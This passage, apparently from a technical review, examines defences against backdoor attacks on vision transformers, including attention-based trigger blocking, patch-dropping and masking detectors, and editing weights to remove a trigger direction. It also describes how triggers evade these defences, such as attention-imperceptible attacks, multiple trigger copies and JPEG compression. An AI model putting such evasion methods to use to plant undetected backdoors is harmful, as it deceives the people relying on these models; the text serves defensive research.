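| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.04 | 76.94 | 0.47 |
| CaiT | 83.9 | 31.0 | 85.30 | 74.2 | 0.66 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.26 | 76.00 | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.59 | 58.95 | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.67 | 55.37 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.94 | 63.53 | 0.04 |

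The first three models use attention and the last three are convolutional. On ViT-Base, successful attacks fell from 307 of 500 images to 82. On ResNet50 they rose by 12 images, so the square did not help. Subramanya and colleagues give somewhat different figures for CaiT in the 2024 version of the study. There, the ASR fell from 81.6% to 31.0% and clean accuracy from 81.72% to 74.20%. That makes the accuracy loss 7.5 points instead of 11.1, still several times the loss on ViT-Base.

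The last column gives the intersection over union of trigger and square, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. ViT-Base averaged 0.47, the score for two equal squares that share 64% of their area. Overlap was much higher on ViT-Base and CaiT than on the convolutional networks, but it doesn't fully predict how well the defence works. CaiT had the highest overlap, yet 31% of attacks on it still succeeded.

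The share of triggered images classified correctly also rose, from 21.4% to 66% on ViT-Base and from 5.8% to 56.8% on CaiT. ViT-Base still assigned 16.4% of triggered images to the attacker's class, and it assigned the remaining 17.6% to other wrong classes.

The averages hide large differences between pairs of classes. On ViT-Base, the defence cut the ASR from 84% to 6% when the attacker wanted locomotives labelled as tiger beetles, but only from 68% to 30% for mountain bikes and iPods. On PatchConv, the defence made one attack more successful, raising the share of hot dog images with the trigger that were labelled "toyshop" from 18% to 36%. The increase is nine images, but it shows that a black square can itself change how the model labels an image.

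The method also lowers accuracy on clean images, because the hottest spot usually lies on the object. ViT-Base lost 2.1 points and the convolutional networks lost more than ten. Inference also takes about twice as long, because the model must classify every image twice.

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that the failure on convolutional networks comes from the architecture, not the heatmap method. They tried two other methods on ResNet18, and the ASR stayed between 42% and 43%, so a fault specific to Grad-CAM is unlikely. This test can't fully separate architecture from method, though, because GradRollout needs attention weights and can't run on a ResNet.

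To reduce the loss on clean images, the researchers also covered the hottest region during training, so the model learned to classify objects with a piece missing. In the table below, "source accuracy" is accuracy on clean images of the class under attack. The "token drop" version removes the tokens for the hottest region instead of covering it with a black square.

| ViT-Base training | Source accuracy, no defence (%) | ASR, no defence (%) | Source accuracy, defended (%) | ASR, defended (%) |
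|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.40 | 61.40 | 73.20 | 16.40 |
| With blocking | 79.80 | 59.00 | 76.40 | 12.60 |
| With token drop | 88.33 | 42.00 | 82.67 | 8.00 |

Blocking during training gave a modest improvement on every measure. Token drop looks far better, but the comparison is uncertain because its results may cover a different set of classes. Its source accuracies aren't multiples of 0.2 percentage points, as averages over ten classes of 50 images would be.

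### What the defender knew and what the attacker could change

The defender knew the size of the trigger but didn't need to match it exactly. Subramanya and colleagues varied the square from 10 to 70 pixels wide and found the lowest ASR at 30, the trigger's true width, but in the 2024 study every size did better than no defence. The defence does require the trigger to be small and in one place. An attack such as PASTA allows many copies of a trigger, which a single square won't cover.

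The attacks were also fairly weak, with only 0.05% of the training images poisoned. Even without a defence, ViT-Base did not assign 38.6% of triggered images to the attacker's class. A backdoor that works on nearly every image may still work when the square covers only part of the trigger.

Most importantly, the researchers again trained only the final linear layer on the poisoned data, so the clean and poisoned models had identical attention layers. On a given triggered image, raw attention and plain rollout would produce the same heatmap for both models, so an auditor couldn't use them to tell which was compromised. Only GradRollout can differ, because it uses the class score, which depends on the final layer. The experiment doesn't show what the heatmap would highlight if an attacker had trained the attention layers, which could make the trigger more or less conspicuous.

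The defence treats every image the same way, so it also doesn't detect which images have a trigger. One could flag images whose label changes when the square is added, but Subramanya and colleagues don't report how often that would wrongly flag clean images. The accuracy losses suggest that this would happen regularly.

### Attention as an explanation

Using an attention heatmap to find a trigger requires inferring that the patch with the most attention is responsible for the answer. Natural language processing researchers have disputed this kind of inference for years. Abnar and Zuidema list Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) among the works that object to treating attention as an explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) among those that find it can still offer plausible and meaningful interpretations. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that attention weights don't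 necessarily match the relative importance of the input tokens.

The mismatch arises partly because a head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, and the heatmap shows only the weights. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector that would add 0.2 to the attacker's class score at a weight of 1, so it contributes 0.1. Another patch has a weight of only 0.05, but its value vector would add 4, so it contributes 0.2. The first patch looks ten times hotter on the heatmap, although the second has twice the effect. GradRollout partly corrects for this because the gradient depends on how the value vector affects the class score. But a gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a trigger is a large one.

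The two sides of the debate are easier to reconcile if a heatmap is treated as a suggestion of where to look. Covering the highlighted patch and classifying the image again tests that suggestion. If the answer stays the same, the patch was probably not responsible for it. If the answer changes, the patch mattered, but it could be an ordinary part of the object, such as a bird's beak. The result applies only to the model's answer on that one image.

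### Hot spots in clean images

Many ViTs have bright spots in their attention maps that mark neither the object nor a trigger. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced them to patch tokens whose vectors have about ten times the usual norm (length). In the giant version of DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels, 2.37% of patch tokens exceeded the paper's norm threshold. At that rate, an image with 196 patches would have four or five. These tokens tend to lie on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

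Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what information the tokens contain. The classifiers could identify the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1% of the time from a high-norm token, but only 17.1% of the time from a normal one. They could recover a token's position in the image less often from high-norm tokens (22.8%) than from normal ones (41.7%). The researchers interpret this to mean that the model discards redundant information about a patch of background and reuses the token to store information about the whole image.

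A model can rely on a token without relying on the image patch underneath it, and a heatmap doesn't distinguish the two cases. An auditor who saw a bright spot on a patch of sky might suspect a faint trigger there, when the model is only using that token to store information.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, give the best evidence that the location of a bright spot in an attention map has little to do with what the patch shows. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, a handful of MLP neurons give some patch tokens high norms, and the CLS token's attention to those patches rises immediately afterwards. By editing these neurons' activations, they could move the bright spots to any patches they chose, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. Setting the activations to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the high-norm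 tokens. Moving the activations to an extra token outside the image left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%.

The same edit can replace the black square. Since high-norm tokens lose their local information, Jiang and colleagues moved them onto misleading text in images, and report a 43% improvement in robustness to attacks that use such text. As with the black square, the defender first has to know where the misleading region is.

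The later study *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that models need these tokens. It removed the five most active sparse features from such tokens, and the model's representation changed by only 0.31%. However, it used DINOv2-small and selected the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found that this model has no real high-norm outliers, so the small effect is little evidence about models that do have them.

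Attention can also shift without much effect on the answer. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In these models, some tokens, called attention sinks, absorb much of the attention whatever their content. When the researchers removed a sink from the image in models with full attention, its share of the attention went to a sink in the text rather than to the object in question, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

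Small models can have these spots too. Darcet and colleagues saw high-norm tokens in only the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small models of other families, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B. The original DINO had none.

Ignoring every high-norm token would prevent some false alarms, but not all. It would work where attention peaks and high norms coincide, as they do in the examples in *SinkPruner* (2026). But Baxevanakis and colleagues found a strong attention peak in DINOv2-L on a token whose norm was not unusual, so a filter based on norms would miss it.

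The 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that the spots in ViTs are concentrated at the edges of the image. Attackers often put small triggers in a corner, so the location of the spots makes them easier to mistake for triggers. These studies weren't about backdoors, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for trigger detection. A spot could also make the image-blocking defence miss a trigger, because the square would cover the background and leave the trigger visible. GradRollout should reduce this risk when attention to the spot has little effect on the class score.

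### Cleaner maps are not always more faithful

Darcet and colleagues addressed this by training new models with four registers each. Registers are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch and that the model can use for storage. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, the attention maps became smoother, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. The survey describes this as moving the sinks to the registers rather than removing them.

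Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether the smoother maps show what the model uses. In DINOv2 models with registers, they restricted the CLS token in the last layer to either the patches or the registers, and they did this for four model sizes. In the small and base models, the patches alone almost reproduced the normal output. In the large and giant models they did not, and in the giant model the registers alone came closer. For one image, the giant model's attention map looked clean, but the output from the patches alone had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two vectors were nearly at right angles.

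In such a model, a trigger's influence could reach the CLS token through the registers and never appear in the last layer's attention map over the patches. Rollout might still reveal it, because rollout follows attention from the registers back to the patches in earlier layers. Lappe and Giese found a similar separation in large models without registers, where the CLS token carries information forward from earlier layers through its own residual path. Their results are more reassuring for models the size of ViT-Base.

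### Triggers that leave no hot spot

The softmax can hide a change that all the patches share. If a distributed trigger raises every patch's attention score by the same amount $c$, the ratio between the weights of patches $j$ and $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{e^{s_k + c}} = e^{s_j - s_k}$$

which doesn't depend on $c$. The heatmap keeps its shape. The trigger can still affect the answer through the value vectors. If it shifts each patch's value vector by $d$, and the CLS token gives itself a weight of $a_0$, the head's output shifts by $(1 - a_0)\,d$, however the remaining attention is divided among the patches. Real distributed triggers are less uniform than this, since a warp changes an edge more than a plain wall, but they have no single patch on which attention must settle.

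The image-blocking defence did little against WaNet's warps. On ViT-Base, covering the most-attended spot with a square lowered the ASR from 41.8% to 36.0%. Covering a random spot lowered it to 39.6%, so only 3.6 points of the reduction came from using attention to place the square. Against the hidden trigger, the same defence lowered the ASR by 45 points. The square leaves more than 98% of a warped image unchanged wherever it is placed.

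Even a small, localised trigger doesn't guarantee a hot spot in the attention map. Wang, Wang and Jing showed in *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2025) that attacks can be designed to leave attention maps almost unchanged.

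## Testing inputs by dropping, shuffling and masking patches

A defender can disturb patches at random many times and watch how the model's answer changes, instead of covering only the spot that a heatmap highlights. The answer often changes differently for triggered images than for clean ones.

Tests that drop, shuffle or mask patches barely inspect a model's internals. The two main ones, PatchDrop and PatchShuffle, need only the predicted label, so a defender without access to the weights or attention maps could run them. They rely on just one fact about a ViT's internals, that it processes an image as a grid of patches. BackdoorIDS, a method from March 2026, requires slightly more access because it uses the image encoder's output vector. These tests also set a baseline, since a method that needs full access to the model should outperform one that needs only its outputs.

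### Dropping and shuffling

Doan and colleagues divide the image into a square grid of cells, which need not match the ViT's own patches. PatchDrop removes cells at random. PatchShuffle keeps all the cells but rearranges them at random. Both act before the model adds positional encodings, so a cell that moves gets the encoding of its new position.

On ViTs with a BadNets backdoor triggered by a small square in the corner of the image, PatchDrop hardly reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, even when it removed almost half the image. The attack success rate, however, fell sharply when much less was removed. An object can still be recognized from the remaining patches, but the trigger appears in only one place and is lost if the patches there are dropped.

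PatchShuffle had the opposite effect on ReFool's reflection triggers, lowering clean accuracy a lot and the attack success rate only slightly. A reflection over the whole scene leaves a trace in every patch, so it remains detectable after shuffling breaks up the object's outline. PatchDrop was less useful against these triggers because the model can still recognize both the reflection and the object when a few patches are missing.

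Dropping cells should change the label unusually often if the image contains a sticker, while shuffling cells should change it unusually rarely if the image contains a distributed trigger.

### Counting label changes

The defender runs each test $T$ times on an image $x$ and counts how often the label differs from the original one:

$$F_d(x) = \mathbf{1}\{d_1 \neq y\} + \dots + \mathbf{1}\{d_T \neq y\}, \qquad F_s(x) = \mathbf{1}\{s_1 \neq y\} + \dots + \mathbf{1}\{s_T \neq y\}$$

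Here $y$ is the model's label for the unaltered image, $d_t$ is its label after the $t$-th random drop and $s_t$ is its label after the $t$-th random shuffle. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, so both counts run from 0 to $T$.

To set the thresholds, the defender computes the counts on a small set of clean images (fewer than 1,000 in the experiments). The drop threshold $k_d$ is typically the 90th percentile of $F_d$ on these images, and the shuffle threshold $k_s$ is the 10th percentile of $F_s$. The defender flags a new image if $F_d(x) > k_d$ or $F_s(x) < k_s$. With both rules, the defender doesn't have to know which kind of trigger to expect.

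Suppose $T$ = 20, $k_d$ = 6 and $k_s$ = 12, and a photograph of a frog carries a faint reflection that makes the model answer "dog". Two of the twenty random drops change the label, so $F_d$ = 2 and the image passes the drop rule. Three of the twenty random shuffles change it, so $F_s$ = 3, which is below 12, and the defender flags the image. The same photograph without the reflection might give $F_d$ = 3 and $F_s$ = 18, which passes both rules.

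A clean image can break either rule. If the object is small or hard to classify, losing a few cells may change the label repeatedly. If the model recognises the image by its colour or texture, the label may stay the same after any shuffle. A model that relies on water to identify waterbirds would probably still detect the water after a shuffle, so the test could wrongly flag a spurious feature as a trigger.

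### Detection and false alarms on ViTs

Doan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. Against BadNets, dropping about 10% of the cells in an 8 by 8 grid worked best. The table gives their results for the original ViT. They report the share of clean inputs that pass (99.48%, 98.78% and 64.75% for BadNets), which the table converts into false-alarm rates. The last column shows what share of flags would be correct if 1 input in 1,000 had a trigger.

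| Attack | Dataset | Detection rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Flags that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 90.08 | 0.52 | 14.8 |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 94.89 | 1.22 | 7.2 |
| BadNets | TinyImageNet | 95.80 | 35.25 | 0.3 |
| ReFool | CIFAR-10 | 90.00 | 16.80 | 0.5 |
| ReFool | GTSRB | 84.10 | 4.40 | 1.9 |
| ReFool | TinyImageNet | 90.90 | 12.30 | 0.7 |

With a share $\pi$ of triggered inputs, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of flags that are right is

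$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Among 100,000 inputs, 100 would have a trigger. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the test would flag 90 of these and about 520 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so about 15% of the flagged inputs would have a trigger. On TinyImageNet, it would flag 96 triggered inputs and about 35,200 clean ones, so only about 0.3% of the flagged inputs would have a trigger. The higher detection rate on TinyImageNet makes almost no difference because triggers are so rare. A person could perhaps review the 610 images flagged on CIFAR-10, but reviewing the more than 35,000 flagged on TinyImageNet would be impractical, and rejecting them all would turn away more than a third of the legitimate inputs.

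Doan and colleagues write that their method wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images on ViTs. In the BadNets tests, the ViT model's false-alarm rate was below 3% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but more than ten times higher on TinyImageNet. DeiT's rate was 3.82% on CIFAR-10 and 35.27% on TinyImageNet.

The TinyImageNet rate is also higher than the percentile thresholds should allow. At most 10% of the clean calibration images can lie above the 90th percentile and at most 10% below the 10th, so the two rules together should flag no more than about 20% of similar clean images.

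The test usually worked less well on convolutional networks. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, its detection rate on ResNet-18 was 88.80%, similar to the ViT's, but its false-alarm rate was 10.67%. With ReFool on TinyImageNet, it detected only 12.00% of triggered images on ResNet-18 and 5.10% on BiT, a large pre-trained convolutional network.

### Filtering the training data

The same counts can help someone who has a possibly poisoned training set and no clean images. In a second experiment, Doan and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data for 50 epochs (passes over the data), long enough for it to learn the backdoor. They used this model to find suspicious training images, removed them and trained again.

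When no clean images were available for calibration, the thresholds were set to $k_d = 0$ and $k_s = T$, so a single label change in any of the drops was enough to remove an image. Strict thresholds make sense here because wrongly discarding a clean image loses one training example, whereas missing a few dozen poisoned images can be enough to plant the backdoor again.

| Dataset | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
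|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.47 | 10.01 | 98.93 | 98.94 |
| GTSRB | 96.46 | 0.48 | 98.68 | 98.38 |
| TinyImageNet | 98.02 | 0.51 | 86.46 | 85.57 |

These results are for the ViT and a patch-based attack. The remaining success rates on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are about the same as random guessing among 10 and 200 classes, so the backdoor had effectively stopped working. The clean accuracy of BiT, a convolutional network, fell from 80.99% to 72.34% on TinyImageNet. Doan and colleagues attribute such losses in convolutional networks to the filter discarding more clean images.

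This is the strongest result for patch processing, because the filter removes the backdoor and a high false-alarm rate does little harm. It also requires the most from the defender, who needs the training set and enough computing power to train twice. The experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would remove a distributed trigger.

### Why a sticker can pass the drop test

Liu and colleagues later re-tested the detector on ViTs across four datasets, using older attacks, attacks designed for ViTs and their own attack, PASTA. Its detection and false-alarm rates both averaged about 10%, which is no better than flagging one image in ten at random. On CIFAR-10, it caught 3.4% of BadNets images, compared with 90.08% in the original study.

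Some simple arithmetic suggests why the results differ so much. Dropping 10% of an 8 by 8 grid removes 6 of its 64 cells. If a sticker lies within one cell and works whenever that cell remains, a random drop disables it with a probability of 6/64, or 9.4%. Over 20 trials, the label should change about twice. The chance of at least one change is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{6}{64}\right)^{20} \approx 0.86$$

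With $k_d$ = 0, the defender would catch about 86% of these images. With $k_d$ = 6, the defender would catch an image only if its label changed at least seven times, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

The right threshold depends on how consistently the model classifies clean images when patches are dropped. If nearly all of them keep the same label after every drop, the 90th percentile of $F_d$ is 0 and the test works well. On a harder dataset, many clean images change label several times, which raises the threshold to a level that triggered images seldom reach. The drop rule then fails because it flags images that change label often, while triggered images change less often than many clean ones.

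A threshold of zero on all three datasets would also explain the odd TinyImageNet result. It would catch most stickers, but it would flag every clean image whose label changed even once, which could well be a third of clean images in a 200-class dataset. This is only a guess, and stickers may also be more fragile than the calculation assumes. On Liu and colleagues' ten-class subset of ImageNet, dropping patches cut the success rate of BadNets to 58.20%.

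The shuffle rule has a similar weakness. If at least a tenth of clean images keep their label in every shuffle, the 10th percentile of $F_s$ is zero, and the rule can't flag any image because no count is below zero. In the same re-test, the ViTs still classified 61% to 73% of clean images correctly after shuffling, so a zero threshold may explain why the detector missed nearly all WaNet and DBIA images, even though both triggers usually survived the shuffle.

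The drop test is even weaker when an image contains several copies of a trigger. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that the detector caught 73.4% of PASTA images when the trigger was in one fixed patch, but 4.0% when it was in ten patches. *DF-LoGiT* reports the same problem for an attack that activates when any two of three small triggers are present. With DeiT-small on ImageNet and 20 trials per image, the 90th-percentile rule gave $k_d$ = 6 and flagged 9.04% of clean images, 6.15% of images with two triggers and none of those with all three.

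### Masking until the trigger fails

If a model's output for a triggered image stays unusually steady when patches are altered, that steadiness may reveal the trigger. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test inputs to pretrained encoders. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, a vector that summarises its content, and users build a classifier or captioning system on top of it. The encoder may not predict labels, so there may be no label changes to count.

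Huang and colleagues describe two stages as they gradually mask a triggered image. In the first, which they call attention hijacking, the encoder gives nearly all its attention to the trigger, so masking other parts hardly changes the embedding. In the second, attention restoration, the masks cover enough of the trigger to disable it, attention returns to the ordinary content, and the embedding jumps. A clean image causes no such shift in attention, so its embedding should drift gradually as masks cover more of it.

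The method turns this difference into a test in five steps:

1. Divide the image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 cells and mask them one at a time in random order, keeping the earlier masks in place.
2. Run each version through the encoder and keep the embeddings from the first three-quarters of the sequence. After that, even a clean image has lost so much that its embedding may jump.
3. Take the first five embeddings and compute their average cosine distance from one another, $\tilde{P}$. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and grows with the angle between them.
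4. Multiply $\tilde{P}$ by a scaling factor $s$ to get a radius.
5. Group all the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points if a chain of close neighbours connects them. The radius determines what counts as close. One cluster means that the image is clean, and more than one means that it is triggered.

For example, let $s$ = 50. If the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average, the radius is 0.05. When the trigger fails, the embedding might jump by 0.4, which is more than the radius, so DBSCAN splits the sequence in two. The first five embeddings of a clean image might be 0.004 apart, which gives a radius of 0.2. If no later step is larger than that, all the embeddings form one chain.

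The method needs no clean images and no training, but the user has to choose $s$. Huang and colleagues set it to 5 for smaller ResNet encoders and 50 for large pretrained models, whose embeddings of clean images start out closer together. They report that a wide range of values works. A larger $s$ reduces both false alarms and detections.

### How well BackdoorIDS works

The experiments cover four attacks and five encoders, with triggers in 5% of the test images. BadEncoder and Drupe put a white square in the corner of a small image. BadCLIP puts an optimised patch in the centre. BadVision blends its trigger over the whole image and targets the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. Only the last two rows of the table involve ViTs. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate, in per cent. DeDe is a competing method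 that trains a decoder to reconstruct images and flags those it reconstructs badly.

| Attack and encoder | Patch processing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 22.73 | 89.01 / 18.50 | 95.78 / 17.38 |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 74.66 / 25.13 | 69.94 / 20.94 | 82.75 / 19.18 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 63.11 / 31.84 | 70.20 / 25.26 | 93.08 / 28.38 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ViT-B/32 | 82.97 / 26.78 | 55.12 / 27.97 | 95.84 / 25.76 |
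| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 41.00 / 27.54 | 7.00 / 29.68 | 97.00 / 23.78 |

BackdoorIDS had the highest detection rate in every row and the lowest false-alarm rate in all but one. Patch processing also did much better here than in the re-tests on ViT classifiers. One reason may be that the localised triggers were larger (the white square covers almost a tenth of the image), so a random drop was more likely to hit part of them.

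The false-alarm rates are still high. The test of BadCLIP on the ViT used 2,500 triggered images and 47,500 clean ones. At the measured rates, BackdoorIDS flagged about 2,400 of the triggered images and 12,200 of the clean ones, so only 16% of its flags were correct, even with one image in twenty triggered. If one image in 1,000 were triggered, about 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

Rejecting every flagged image lowered BadCLIP's success rate on the ViT from 99.99% to 4.12%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 61.39% to 46.92%, counting each rejected clean image as an error. SampDetox, which tries to clean the images instead of rejecting them, kept slightly more accuracy (49.34%), but the attack still succeeded 46.57% of the time.

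A coarser 8 by 8 grid looks like a better choice for many uses. On the same encoder, it lowered the false-alarm rate from 25.76% to 6.67%, but also lowered the detection rate from 95.84% to 86.4%. With this grid, about 40% of the flags in the test would have been correct. Detection and false-alarm rates varied by less than two points across ten random mask orders.

Drupe, which trains the encoder to give triggered and clean images similar distributions of embeddings, was the hardest attack to detect. But the trigger worked on only 48.98% of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed, compared with 89.51% of those it caught. Roughly 8% of all triggered images both passed the test and fooled the model.

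Compression caused a more serious failure. When Huang and colleagues saved the BadCLIP images as JPEGs at a quality setting below 40 out of 100, BackdoorIDS could no longer recognise triggered inputs to the ViT. They think compression removes too much fine detail from high-resolution images. If the trigger still works at that quality, an attacker could avoid detection by compressing the image. With BadEncoder, detection declined only slightly at a quality of 20, and the missed triggers no longer worked.

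The tests also leave out some of the triggers that matter most for ViTs. PASTA barely changes the attention maps, so attention hijacking can't explain every ViT backdoor. BackdoorIDS doesn't use attention maps and could still detect such an attack if the embedding stays steady and then jumps, but the experiments include no attack designed to keep attention normal. They also include no trigger small enough to fit inside one cell of the 16 by 16 grid. The method masks only 192 of the 256 cells, so it would leave such a trigger uncovered in a quarter of cases, and there would then be no jump to detect.

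## The direction that carries a trigger through the layers

Dropping or masking patches can show that an image contains a trigger, but not what the trigger does inside the model. Karayalçin and colleagues studied this by comparing a ViT's activations on the same images with and without the trigger. The average difference gives a single direction, and removing it from the weights disabled nearly all the backdoors they tested. They needed the trigger to find the direction, so their method can't yet detect a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

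### Computing the trigger direction

The researcher takes $n$ clean images, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and runs both versions through the model. If $x^\ell$ stands for the activations of a clean image after layer $\ell$, and $x_t^\ell$ for those of its triggered copy, the trigger direction at that layer is

$$r^\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \left(x_t^\ell - x^\ell\right)$$

Both versions show the same object, so the subtraction removes most of what the object contributes.

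Suppose the CLS token's vector had only two numbers. The trigger moves it from (1, 4) to (3, 9) for a frog image, and from (3, 0) to (7, 3) for a truck image. The changes are (2, 5) and (4, 3), and their average is (3, 4). Dividing the average by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). This direction matches neither change exactly, and it would be a poor summary if the trigger moved different images in very different directions.

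Karayalçin and colleagues computed two versions of the direction. One uses only the CLS token and has 768 numbers. The other joins all 197 tokens end to end and has 151,296 numbers, so it also records where in the image the change occurs.

They applied this to 48 ViT-B/16 models published with *BackdoorBench*. The models cover six attacks on CIFAR-10, seven on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and three on TinyImageNet, each with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training images poisoned. Since other people had trained the models, the researchers could not have chosen the training to suit their method. Their averages include only the 33 models with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90%, which leaves out the weaker backdoors.

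### Adding and subtracting the direction

To test whether the direction influences the model's answer or only accompanies the backdoor, Karayalçin and colleagues used steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They added $r^\ell$ to the activations of clean images and counted how many moved to the attacker's class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and counted how many returned to their true class.

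For each model, they report the layer at which the sum of these two success rates increased most from the previous layer. This picks out the layer where the direction starts to work, which isn't necessarily where it works best. They also left the steering strength at its natural value and changed only one layer at a time. Better results may therefore be possible.

| Dataset | Models | ASR, CLS direction added (%) | ASR, all-token direction added (%) | Recovered accuracy, CLS direction subtracted (%) | Recovered accuracy, all-token direction subtracted (%) |
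|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.3 | 96.5 | 22.8 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 62.1 | 87.5 | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 89.0 | 99.5 | 21.6 | 51.9 |
| All | 33 | 67.6 | 93.7 | 21.3 | 53.8 |

With the real trigger, the attack success rate averaged 97.7% and recovered accuracy averaged 2.1%. Adding the all-token direction to clean images worked almost as well as the trigger, and adding the CLS direction alone worked on about two thirds of images. Subtracting the directions was less effective, especially for the CLS token. The other tokens may still carry the trigger after subtraction, and later attention layers can copy it back into the CLS token.

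For triggers that are the same in every image, the 93.7% is weak evidence about how the model represents the trigger. The map from pixels to patch tokens is linear, so adding the average difference directly after that map is equivalent to adding the average pixel change to the photograph. All-token steering in the first layers is therefore close to applying the trigger itself. The CLS result is more informative because the CLS token has no pixels of its own and can hold information about the trigger only after attention has moved it there.

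### Removing the direction from the weights

The second test follows Arditi and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found one direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Every attention and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream through a matrix $W$. Weight orthogonalisation changes that matrix so that it can no longer write along the direction $r$:

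$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

Here $r$ must have a length of 1. Let $r$ = (0.6, 0.8), as in the example above, and let one column of $W$ be (2, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the column contains two units of $r$. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of the new column with $r$ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Once every column has been edited this way, the matrix can't add anything along $r$ for any image.

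Karayalçin and colleagues edited the initial embedding layer and the output matrices of all the attention and MLP layers. These matrices write to one token at a time, so the edit needs a direction with 768 numbers and can't use the all-token version. Each cell in the table gives the percentage before and after the edit.

| Dataset | ASR | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 2.3 → 84.6 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
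| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 2.6 → 51.4 | 78.6 → 78.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.0 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 56.4 | 70.7 → 70.4 |
| All | 97.7 → 6.7 | 2.1 → 64.7 | 82.8 → 82.0 |

This worked much better than steering. It acts on every layer and token and removes however much of the direction each image would have produced, whereas steering subtracts the same average amount from every image.

The edit lowered the ASR of every attack below 5% except Blended on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the training images poisoned, that attack's ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, and recovered accuracy reached 22.8%. Blended puts a different piece of the Hello Kitty picture in each patch, so one direction might not capture them all. But the edit did remove Blended on CIFAR-10, so this can't be the whole explanation.

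Recovered accuracy also stayed well below clean accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the trigger, which still distorts the image after the backdoor has stopped working.

The edit does more serious damage than average clean accuracy shows. The paper's appendix also reports recall, the share of genuine images of a class that the model recognises, evidently for the attacker's target class. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, recall fell from 90% to 0% for TrojanNN, from 75% to 14% for WaNet and from 73% to 38% for BPP. The CIFAR-100 test set has 100 classes of equal size, so a 90-point drop in recall for one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.9 points. The damage was milder on TinyImageNet, where recall at 10% poisoning fell from 92% to 88% for TrojanNN and from 94% to 70% for WaNet.

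The "trigger direction" must therefore contain some of what the model uses to recognise the target class, so an ASR near zero is weaker evidence of a precise repair. A model that never predicts the attacker's label would also have an ASR of zero. The edit did more than suppress a label, since 55.7% of the TrojanNN images returned to their true class. A good baseline would be to delete the target class from the classifier and count how many triggered images then get their true label. If the number were similar, the edit to the residual stream would have added little.

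### When the trigger reaches the CLS token

Repeating the steering test at every layer shows roughly where the trigger's effect enters the CLS token. Adding the CLS direction to clean images generally did nothing in early layers, but the success rate then rose sharply within two or three layers. For SSBA, whose invisible pattern differs from image to image, the rise came at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets.

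WaNet, SSBA and BPP reached the CLS token earlier than the static triggers did. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to what each token contains. A slight warp or a change in colour values affects every patch, so the model can detect it in each token separately and collect the results early. A sticker appears in only one part of the image, so the model needs a detector that depends on position.

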